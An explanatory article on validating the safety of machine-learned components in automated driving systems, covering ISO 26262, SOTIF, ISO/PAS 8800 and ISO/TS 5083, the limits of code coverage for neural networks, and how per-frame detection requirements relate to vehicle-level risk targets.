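# Validating the safety of AI components in automated driving

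## How safety is validated in automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving while stated conditions hold. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), applies the term to two levels of automation. At level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the people in the car are passengers while the system drives.

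Most automated driving systems contain AI components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data instead of rules written by a programmer. One example is a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Before the car goes into service, its developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The car industry had established methods for this long before it used AI components, and the newer standards extend those methods more than they replace them.

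### From a camera image to the steering wheel

A car on a German street approaches a junction with a stop sign, and its front camera captures a frame. The first stage of the software, perception, turns that frame into a description of the surroundings. Neural networks mark the objects in the frame and label them as cars, cyclists, pedestrians or signs. Other software merges the result with earlier frames and with data from radar or lidar (a laser scanner), so that a cyclist who appears in ten frames counts as one cyclist with a position and a speed.

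Kläs and colleagues use a simplified stop-sign detector as their example of a perception component in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). The detector receives images from public streets in Germany and has to recognise any stop sign in them. The failure that matters for safety is a missed sign, and they set a numerical limit on how often that may happen.

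The next stage is prediction, in which a model estimates where each moving object could be over the following few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning then picks a manoeuvre (here, stop at the line) and works out a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. Control converts the trajectory into steering angles and brake pressures many times a second. These stages cover what ISO calls the dynamic driving task, which includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling in real time, but not choosing the destination.

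Learned models are most firmly established in perception, because nobody has written rules that capture what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Prediction is now largely learned as well. Some planners search through candidate trajectories and score them with hand-written formulas, some are trained networks, and many combine the two. Control usually still uses classical feedback methods. Some developers instead train one large network to produce a trajectory from camera images, which makes it harder to test the stages separately.

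A motion planner can react only to what the perception system passes on. The lidar detector in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) consists of several separately trained networks, and the software uses their outputs to compute how uncertain each detection is. Detections whose uncertainty exceeds a set threshold never reach the planner. This protects the planner from phantom obstacles, but if a rejected object is real, the planner gets no information about it from this detector.

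### The operational design domain, verification and validation

Developers try to show that a system is safe only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend it to drive, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. A motorway pilot's ODD might be divided motorways in dry weather. When a level 3 car is about to leave its ODD, the person in the driver's seat has to respond. At level 4, the system itself must be able to bring the car to what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of an incident.

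The ODD also determines what the tests have to include. Tests of a detector for German streets can leave out Japanese stop signs, which are triangular, but they have to cover fog if the ODD includes it.

Verification checks that a system or component meets its written requirements, while validation checks that meeting those requirements makes it safe enough in real use.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is required to find pedestrians up to 25 metres ahead, with a stated limit on the share it may miss. The test team collects images, counts the misses and finds them below the limit, so the detector passes verification. But the ODD includes roads with a speed limit of 70 km/h. At that speed, the car travels almost 10 metres in the half second between capturing the image and starting to brake. Braking at 8 m/s², roughly what dry asphalt allows, it needs about another 24 metres to stop, for a total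 of about 33 metres. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 25 metres, as the requirement allows, the car hits that pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

So the component fails validation even though it meets its specification. To find the problem, someone had to ask what the car does with the detection and at what speed. More images of pedestrians at 25 metres would not have revealed it.

### Conventional practice: hazards, requirements and the V-model

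For ordinary vehicle software, safety work begins well before any code is written. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), from the first edition of ISO 26262, puts a hazard analysis and risk assessment in the concept phase, after engineers define the function under study.

One hazard of an emergency braking function is that the car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing in front of it. Engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard would matter, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. The three ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

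Each hazard with an ASIL yields a safety goal, in this case that the car must not brake hard without cause. This goal is too general to program from, so the engineers break it down into requirements for the system, then for its hardware and software. For example, one software requirement might be that if radar messages fail their checksum for more than 100 milliseconds, the software must cancel any automatic braking within a further 50 milliseconds.

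A tester can work directly from a sentence like that. If the tester feeds in corrupted messages for 90 milliseconds, braking should continue, but after 110 it should stop within the allowed time. Testers choose values on either side of a limit because programmers often get limits wrong. They also keep a record linking requirements to tests, so that an assessor can find any requirement without a test or any test without a requirement.

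Engineers draw the whole sequence as a V, with specification and design running down the left arm in increasing detail and testing running back up the right. At the system level, ISO lists technical safety requirements, a technical safety concept and an architecture on the left, and integration, testing and safety validation on the right. The software level forms a smaller V inside this one. In a draft from ISO (2016), its steps are software safety requirements, architecture, design and implementation of single units, unit tests, integration tests, and verification of the software safety requirements.

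Each step on the right checks the step at the same height on the left. Unit tests check the unit design, and integration tests check the architecture. Safety validation, at the top, checks the safety goals in the vehicle. If a test fails, the engineers know which document to go back to.

### Structural coverage

Tests written from requirements can leave some of the code untested. Structural coverage measures the share of the code, or of its decisions, that the tests exercise.

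A line of code might trigger the brakes if the radar signal is valid and an obstacle is close. A single test in which both conditions are true runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the decision is false and the brakes stay off. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Here that takes three tests: both conditions true, only the radar signal invalid, and only the obstacle distant. A decision with *n* independent conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024, which makes the measure practical. ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC most strongly at ASIL D.

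A gap in code coverage means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose and should be removed. Even full coverage can't reveal a check that the programmer forgot to write, because it measures only the code that exists. Coverage loses most of its meaning for a trained network, which runs nearly the same arithmetic for every image whether or not the answer is right.

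### Four standards

Suppose the car drives straight past the stop sign. Which standard bears on the event depends on the cause.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. Such malfunctions include a failing memory chip corrupting an image, or a programming error losing a detection before it reaches the planner. The standard does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has broken.

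The detector may instead have missed the sign because a branch covered half of it, even though nothing had broken. This would be a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can cause harm without any fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), widely known as SOTIF, covers such insufficiencies. The pedestrian detector's 25-metre requirement is another example, an insufficiency of specification. The standard excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, and it also excludes existing systems such as airbags, for which engineers already have methods they trust.

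ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both kinds of cause in elements that use AI. It addresses output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and focuses mostly on machine learning. It adds what the older standards lack for such elements, including a life cycle for AI development, a way of deriving safety requirements for a model, and a long clause on datasets. The vehicle-level standards still cover hazard analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies beyond automated driving. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not.

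ISO/TS 5083, the 2025 document that supplied the definition of an ADS, covers the complete system at levels 3 and 4, from choosing an acceptable risk through design and testing to operation on the road. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA notes in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were first written for human-driven vehicles, and describes the new document as building on both. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The developer of a stop-sign detector has reason to use all four documents, because a missed sign could result from a faulty chip, a branch blocking the view or a poorly chosen training set. The vehicle manufacturer has to account for all three causes in its safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe.

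All four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they differ in how much they require. ISO 26262 consists largely of requirements on the product and the process that creates it. ISO says that ISO 21448 provides "a general argument framework and guidance". Its annexes are informative, so a company can claim conformity without following them.

ISO/PAS 8800 is harder to classify, because ISO introduces it as guidance but it has a clause on conformity and general requirements in most of the clauses after that. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in vehicles, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A company can be audited against the document, but it sets no performance threshold for a detector. ISO/TS 5083 contains both guidance and requirements, according to ISO, but Annex B, its only annex devoted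 to AI, is informative and so is optional even for a company that follows the rest.

ISO is revising all four documents but had not published a new edition of any of them as of early December 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of a new Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management and the qualification of software components. The German standards body DIN expects the full ISO 26262 series to be finished during 2027 and the new ISO 21448 by the middle of 2028. Both revisions focus on requirements for software and AI-based systems, according to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*. ISO/TS 5083 went back into revision in 2025, only months after publication.

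ISO/PAS 8800 is due for the largest change, since DIN reports that it will become a full standard in four parts. ISO registered the first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, as a project on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define the vocabulary for the series. Its scope statement refers only to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 text lists insufficiencies, systematic errors and hardware errors separately.

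## Why conventional validation falls short for learned components

ISO/PAS 8800 exists because many of the methods in ISO 26262 work poorly or not at all on trained models. Its informative Annex C is ISO's own gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Researchers had published similar analyses earlier. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, 2017) examined hazard analysis and the phases of software development. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) then reviewed every software requirement in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262.

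They also estimated how many of the standard's methods survive. For each ASIL they calculated a weighted share,

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m),

where C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. They then averaged the four results. If nobody can fully specify what the component should do, but people can read how it works, 50% of the review and analysis methods remain and 52% of the testing methods. If the specification is complete but the workings are unreadable, 97% of testing remains but only 26% of review and analysis. A deep perception network has both problems, a combination for which they give no score. The shares count methods, not the faults each method finds, so they are only a rough guide.

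### No complete specification of "pedestrian"

Requirements-based testing needs a requirement that tells the tester the right output for any input. The radar checksum rule does this, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" does not, because nobody can write down conditions that fit every pedestrian and nothing else. Salay and Czarnecki try two conditions. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description excludes a person in a wheelchair. Practically all pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall, but so are dustbins. Describing people by their body parts doesn't solve the problem either, because "leg" and "torso" are just as hard to define in pixels.

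A training set cannot replace a specification because it contains only a finite number of examples, while a specification covers every possible input. The dangerous cases are also often the rarest. Checking that a model agrees with its training set does not verify the model, because training adjusts it until it agrees. Without a specification, testers can no longer trace each behaviour to a requirement or show that the tests cover everything the component must do.

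Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers check at the start of development whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they must program it rather than use machine learning. They think "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets this test, because radar or lidar with ordinary signal processing can do it. A car that only has to avoid obstacles may not need to know which ones are people, but it does need to know if it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles. The distinction is less clear in traffic, where braking hard for every drifting plastic bag is also hazardous.

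### Behaviour fixed by data

Code review works because an engineer can read the rule that triggers the brakes. A neural network's code describes only how to multiply and add. What the network recognises depends on its weights, often millions of numbers set during training, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading them.

Engineers also cannot check a learned component's safety measures one at a time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, discusses this problem. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In ordinary software, engineers usually design the measures against different risks so that they do not interfere with each other, and verify each one separately. If a team adds images of half-covered stop signs to a neural network's training data, the new images may not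 have the intended effect, and they may change how the network handles signs it used to recognise.

### Why full code coverage shows almost nothing

A network runs nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so one picture of an empty sky can produce 100% statement coverage. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless but leave the coverage at 100%.

TR 5469 keeps structural coverage for the software libraries and the code that describes the model, but states that the result is less informative than for traditional code and that adequate coverage of the possible inputs can be hard to achieve.

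Researchers first tried to develop coverage measures suited to neural networks. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Ten randomly chosen inputs achieved 100% code coverage on every network they tried, but neuron coverage stayed below 34%. Other researchers adapted MC/DC to neural networks, and Salay and Czarnecki listed both as candidate measures in 2018.

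Later experiments undermined the use of structural coverage to judge how well a test suite exercises a neural network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found only a weak correlation between such coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in natural test sets. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that test suites generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural images and were biased towards certain outputs. One plausible explanation is that a single neuron rarely corresponds to a situation on the road, so a test suite can activate every neuron without including, for example, a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

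No replacement has acquired the standing that MC/DC has for code. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed "surprise adequacy" in 2019, which measures how far a test input's internal activations lie from those seen in training. In standards, the emphasis has moved from covering the network to covering its inputs. TR 5469 sets four questions for the test data:

- Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
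- Do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk?
- Are they numerous and diverse enough?
- Do the results stay stable across variations that a person would regard as the same case?

An engineer can answer these questions for a stop-sign detector, but only for the scenarios and variations that somebody thought to list.

### Similar inputs, different outputs

Testers cannot try every input to an ordinary program either, so they divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and try one or a few from each. If the braking function correctly cancels after 110 milliseconds of corrupted radar messages, they have good reason to expect the same after 130, because the code compares the time with a single limit.

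Passing one test is much weaker evidence that a neural network will handle similar cases than it is for conventional software. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem brittleness. In one of its examples, pasting a guitar over a picture of a monkey makes a detector report a person. In video, a detector may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed. Detecting one stop sign in fog is therefore poor evidence that the network will detect the next one. The test team needs many foggy images and a measured failure rate, as well as tests that deliberately vary the same scene.

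TR 5469 lists testing by classes as a technique that also applies to AI. Classes such as fog, darkness and partial covering are still useful for organising a test set, but with a learned component, passing one test no longer shows that the component can handle the whole class.

### Errors without a visible cause

When a conventional program fails a test, the programmer finds the faulty line of code, corrects it and runs the test again. In principle, programmers can remove every software error on known inputs. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that under ISO 26262 every failed test is serious and needs careful assessment, at every ASIL. A learned detector, however, normally fails on some of its test set and has no faulty line to correct. The team can add data and retrain the network, but cannot tell from its weights whether this has removed the cause.

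A component can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If images with pedestrians happen to be brighter on average than images without them, a detector could score well by responding to brightness. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require an analysis of why each test passed or failed, which is hard to do for a model whose workings nobody understands. According to Abrecht and colleagues, this opacity mostly limits evaluation to statistical tests of a black box.

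### Performance that changes with the environment

Conventional software that passes its tests keeps following the same written rules after release. A released neural network's weights also do not change by themselves, but its error rate depends on what the camera sees. When electric scooters appeared in cities, many existing datasets contained none, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally have labelled the riders as pedestrians. A prediction model would then predict that the riders would move at walking pace. Seasons, ageing sensors and a different type of camera can also change the inputs.

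TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. With concept drift, for example, a distance that was safe for an industrial machine may become unsafe when the operator raises its speed, even though the sensor's readings look the same. Both kinds of drift gradually make pre-release test results less valuable as evidence, so someone has to monitor performance in operation.

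### Deciding whether a component needs more

Not every AI component has these problems. TR 5469 offers a way to sort them, using a technology class and a usage level.

The class depends on what methods are known for reducing the risk. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

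The usage level describes what the AI does. At level A1, the AI runs inside a safety-relevant system that can act automatically on its output. Level A2 covers uses without automated decisions, such as some diagnostic functions. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a safety system has to intervene. At level D, strict separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function at all.

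Existing standards are enough for Class I technology and for any class at level D. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs additional requirements. Class III technology at those levels has no accepted route, so a developer would have to redesign the function or isolate the model. For levels A1 to C, the scheme also assumes the model stops learning before release.

ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI and equates this case with Class I, although ISO/PAS 8800 does not use such labels. The guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 becomes relevant when safety requirements can foreseeably be assigned to the AI.

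A small model might correct brake pressure using temperature, vehicle load and pad wear. The trained model is a weighted sum with three weights and a constant, and its correction must never exceed 2 bar in either direction. A weighted sum reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners of the permitted input range. Three inputs give 2³ = 8 corners, so eight calculations are enough to prove that the requirement holds for every permitted input. An engineer can also check that each weight has a sensible sign. TR 5469 allows Class I treatment for models like this, whose learned parameters people have analysed and verified.

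A camera network receives about three million values from a one-megapixel colour image and passes them through many nonlinear layers, so its extreme outputs need not occur at the corners of the input range. No limit on an output value can express the main requirement, which is to recognise a sign whenever there is one. TR 5469 uses a similar camera network for driving as an example and places it at level A1 in Class II, on the grounds that engineers can name available methods for each property of concern, such as robustness. This shows that methods exist, but not that they are good enough for a particular car.

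Conventional methods are still partly sufficient for some AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) covers a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The model needs ISO/PAS 8800 as well as ISO 26262, but not ISO 21448, because it has no complex sensors. A conventional safeguard can also reduce what a developer has to show about an AI component. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (2022) gives the example of a friction clutch, where ordinary code determines the permitted pressure and AI optimises comfort and wear within that limit. This is much harder for trajectory planning, because there are too many possible trajectories for a simple rule to check.

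### How much of the problem comes from the open road?

In the position paper *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers separate AI problems from other problems too sharply. The paper, with co-authors from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, attributes much of the difficulty to the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, a problem hand-written software would also face. They regard three things as specific to AI: the models' black-box character, their sensitivity to small input changes, and dataset properties such as labels and class distributions.

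In one hypothetical example, a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked cars. The automated car is going too fast to stop because its specification did not include the possibility that a hidden area might contain a person. This omission is equally dangerous whether the software is learned or programmed, but correcting it in a learned component may also require training images in which the hidden areas are labelled.

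Applied to the five reasons above, the argument holds for some and not for others:

- **Specification:** a programmer writing rules for pedestrians would also have no complete definition to work from. This difficulty comes from the open road.
- **Behaviour fixed by data:** this is specific to learned components. Hand-written rules for pedestrians might be bad, but a reviewer could read them and object.
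- **Brittleness:** hand-written image processing can also change its answer abruptly, but usually at thresholds that a tester can find in the code and test on both sides. The unpredictable version is specific to learned components.
- **Opaque errors:** any large system can be hard to debug, but the lack of a readable rule behind an individual decision comes from the model.
- **Changing performance:** this one divides. New kinds of vehicle would defeat old hand-written rules too, whereas a mismatch between training images and the car's actual camera is mainly a problem of learning from data.

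Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch had made a similar distinction a year earlier. They group fourteen safety concerns under four headings. The concerns under open-world context and evaluation apply to any component for automated driving, while those under data preparation and the characteristics of deep networks apply only to deep learning. They too split the last of the five reasons, placing change over time under open-world context and mismatched data sources under data preparation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also supports the distinction. Its statistical methods proved largely applicable to any technology, and learned components needed extra care mainly over issues such as overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones.

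Nolte and colleagues are therefore right about specification and about part of the drift problem. In practice, a manufacturer can analyse the road environment once for the whole vehicle. The component itself still needs work, and they do not claim otherwise. By the 2018 estimate, the missing specification rules out about half of the testing methods. The component's unreadable workings rule out only 3% of testing methods, but three quarters of review and analysis methods. The 3% is probably too low for neural networks, because it is possible only if code coverage counts as still usable.

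*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the standards and finds that even together they leave gaps, because the limitations of deep networks are so varied. It finds no explicit mention of deep networks in ISO 21448, although Annex D discusses machine learning.

### Components that ISO 26262 does not rate as safety-critical

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that an AI component rated QM ("quality management"), which is below ASIL A, may still need further safety work.

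One example is a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but requires them to keep supervising. A perception module checks whether the car is on a suitable road. In this example, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the module wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and a wrongly computed trajectory takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle.

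In the ISO 26262 analysis, the Qualcomm team rated severity, exposure and controllability at 2 each, meaning severe injuries that people would probably survive, a situation with a low probability, and an event that drivers can normally control. Together these ratings give QM, but one step more exposure would have given ASIL A. Under ISO 21448, the team again rated severity and controllability at 2. Because both are above zero, the standard calls for an assessment of the remaining risk even though exposure is low.

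Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed, for their example, that the remaining risk was too high. They did not measure it, so the case is not evidence of how often QM components are dangerous. But it shows that a QM rating covers only malfunctions, while the module can cause a collision without malfunctioning. A developer who wants to exclude an AI component from the further work therefore needs a separate reason under ISO 21448.

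The table lists what each of the five reasons adds to the conventional requirements, which continue to apply.

| Reason | Conventional method it weakens | Main origin | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Requirements-based testing and traceability | Open road | Specify the behaviour as far as possible, set measurable limits on failures, and write requirements for the data |
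| Behaviour fixed by data | Code review, structural coverage, separate checks of each safety measure | Learned model | Check the training and test data, and measure coverage over the input conditions |
| Similar inputs, different outputs | Testing one representative per class | Learned model | Test many examples per condition, with deliberate variations and consecutive video frames |
| Errors without a visible cause | Debugging and correcting individual faults | Learned model | Estimate failure rates on unseen data, and investigate why tests pass or fail |
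| Performance that changes with the environment | Relying on test results from before release | Both | Monitor inputs and performance in operation, and validate again after changes |

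## Setting measurable safety requirements for the component

No one can fully specify what makes an object a stop sign, but engineers can limit how often a detector may miss one. They must derive that limit from the risk allowed for the whole vehicle. To judge whether a miss rate is acceptable, they need to know how many stop signs the car will encounter and what happens when it fails to stop at one.

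### From tolerable risk to an allowed failure probability

The work starts with an acceptance criterion, which states how much residual risk is acceptable. From it the developer derives a validation target, a measurable value that the tests have to demonstrate before anyone can claim that the vehicle meets the criterion. For hazards that come in separate encounters, as stop signs do, a simple product links the two:

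R = λ · p · h

R is the number of collisions per kilometre, λ is the encounter rate (stop signs per kilometre), p is the probability that the component fails in an encounter, and h is the probability that such a failure ends in a collision. The largest allowed failure probability is then

p_max = R_max / (λ · h).

In an example with illustrative values, missed stop signs may cause at most one collision per 10 million kilometres, the car meets a stop sign every 5 kilometres, and one in a hundred missed signs leads to a collision (h = 0.01). The detector may then miss at most 10⁻⁷ / (0.2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of stop signs, or one in 20,000. In a district with a stop sign every 500 metres, the limit would tighten to one in 200,000. If the developer has no good estimate of h and cautiously sets it to 1, the limit becomes a hundred times stricter.

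*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that drives along a straight road and brakes for stationary objects. The car hits every object it fails to brake for. If it encounters fewer than one object per 100 kilometres and fails to brake for fewer than one in 1,000, it has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Both rates are estimates, and their uncertainties add up. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, the bound on collisions holds with at least 90% confidence.

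In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) divide a perception component's tolerable crash rate among the hazardous situations that the analysis has identified, and reserve part of it for those it has not. Allowing a higher crash rate from missed stop signs therefore means allowing a lower one from other hazards, such as missed pedestrians.

### Why test driving cannot settle the matter

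It would be simpler to skip the decomposition, drive the finished car and count the crashes. The trouble is the distance. To show with confidence C that the failure rate per mile is below F, a fleet has to drive

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without a single failure. At 95% confidence this is about 3/F. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. That is the best case, with no deaths at all. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

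Motorways are safer than other roads, so the test must be longer. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) still cites a calculation that a developer would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres to demonstrate, at the 5% significance level, an improvement on a benchmark of one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres. Over that distance, a car that merely matches human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average, and would have five or fewer only about 7% of the time. A car twice as safe would average five, so it would pass the test only about half the time.

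Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, by the company's own data, these cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This mileage now provides substantial evidence about injuries, but Clubic notes that it is still too low to isolate fatal crashes. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, which leaves little to compare.

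These miles were also driven after release, so they could not have supported the decision to release. A software change would also put their value in doubt. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated that demonstrating a target of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and argued that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again. This is strict, since some changes are demonstrably harmless, but when a network is retrained it is hard to tell which changes are harmless.

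### What component targets gain, and what they assume

Splitting the risk into factors lets the developer measure each one where that is easiest. In one example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues want to show with 90% confidence that there is fewer than one collision per million kilometres. If the true rates are half the permitted ones, this requires sampling about 16,000 detections and counting obstacles along 26,500 kilometres of road. A direct test would require at least 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The obstacle count also stays valid when the detector changes, so the developer only has to measure the detections again, which can be done overnight on recorded data.

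Redundancy could reduce the data needed for validation much further. If two sensing subsystems each fail with a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail at once is about one in a billion. Using this kind of reasoning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that validating sensing needs around 100,000 hours of data, compared with a billion hours for the direct test. But the whole reduction depends on the failures being independent. Heavy spray can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, and two networks trained on similar data may both fail to recognise the same unusual trailer.

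Even without redundancy, the decomposition needs assumptions that a road test doesn't, including that the rest of the car works as designed and that the list of hazardous situations is nearly complete. Salay and colleagues suggest basing the list on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the other 0.6% to estimate what the list misses. This works only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, and they may well crash in new ones. The encounter rate can also depend on the component. If the planner avoids busy roads because the detector is poor there, the car meets fewer of the situations the developer counted.

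Component targets replace one impossible measurement with several feasible ones and a set of claims that someone has to justify, but the vehicle itself still needs testing.

### The requirements in the BSI stop-sign case

A use case from the British standards body BSI shows what such targets look like once somebody writes them down. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and converts it into a probability of missing any single sign, using the number of signs the car should meet. He gives no values for this step. In the illustrative calculation above, it would be 0.016 misses per 1,000 miles, spread over about 320 signs. (His detector is separate from the one in the paper by Kläs and colleagues, and the targets of the two cannot be combined.)

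The car gets many chances to see each sign because its camera delivers a series of frames as the car approaches. Hawkins derives three safety requirements that take into account the frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance.

SR1 requires the component to detect stop signs on the planned path, and locate them correctly, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. The distance has to leave room for a comfortable stop. A car travelling at about 60 km/h can stop within 80 metres if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², after a half-second delay.

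SR2 limits false detections, since a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. At ten frames per second, that still allows a false report every ten seconds on average, so later software would have to filter them out. It could also mean that the component must never report a non-existent sign with a confidence above 99%, which would allow any number of false reports at 98%. Read literally, the sentence even permits false detections in up to 99% of frames, which nobody can have intended. A tester could not write a pass/fail check for SR2 without first finding out which meaning was intended.

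SR3 requires the system to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If the system misplaces a sign, the sign may seem to apply to the wrong lane or road. For example, a car on a motorway might brake for a sign meant for vehicles leaving the motorway.

### The same 5% can mean no lost signs or many

SR1 sets a limit per frame, while the risk calculation needs one per sign. The two can come apart completely.

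A detector can meet a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames and still miss some signs entirely. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover 80 metres, which gives roughly 60 frames per sign at ten frames per second. A test with 100 signs then has 6,000 frames, and the requirement allows the detector to miss the sign in 300 of them. If it misses three scattered frames at each sign, it still detects every sign in 57 frames. But the same 300 misses could be all 60 frames at each of five signs, in which case the car passes those five without detecting them.

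The probability that a detector satisfying SR1 misses a sign completely ranges from 0.05⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁸, if misses in different frames are independent, to 0.05 if they always occur together. The detector could therefore exceed the illustrative limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a thousandfold or fall below it by a margin too large to be meaningful. Vaicenavicius and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst dependence when they argue that a system is safe, and independence when they argue that it is unsafe. This is sound, but under the worst case a 95% detection rate per frame guarantees only a 95% detection rate per sign.

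Errors cluster in practice. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a case from a public dataset in which a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, through 39 consecutive frames. Missed objects cluster for similar reasons. For example, a branch that covers half of a stop sign in one frame usually covers it in the next.

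Salay and colleagues calculate how many missed frames are dangerous when a lidar detector fails to see a car stopped ahead. The automated car drives at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes ten frames per second. Its tracker, the software that follows objects from one frame to the next, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. Using braking physics and simulation, they find that a crash can occur if the tracker then loses the stopped car for about half a second, or five more frames. The detector must therefore miss the car in at least 14 of up to 55 frames for a crash to occur.

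The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames, or at most 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in one approach is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 87,000. The paper concedes that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the entire 6.7% came from such cars, one approach in 15 would be hazardous.

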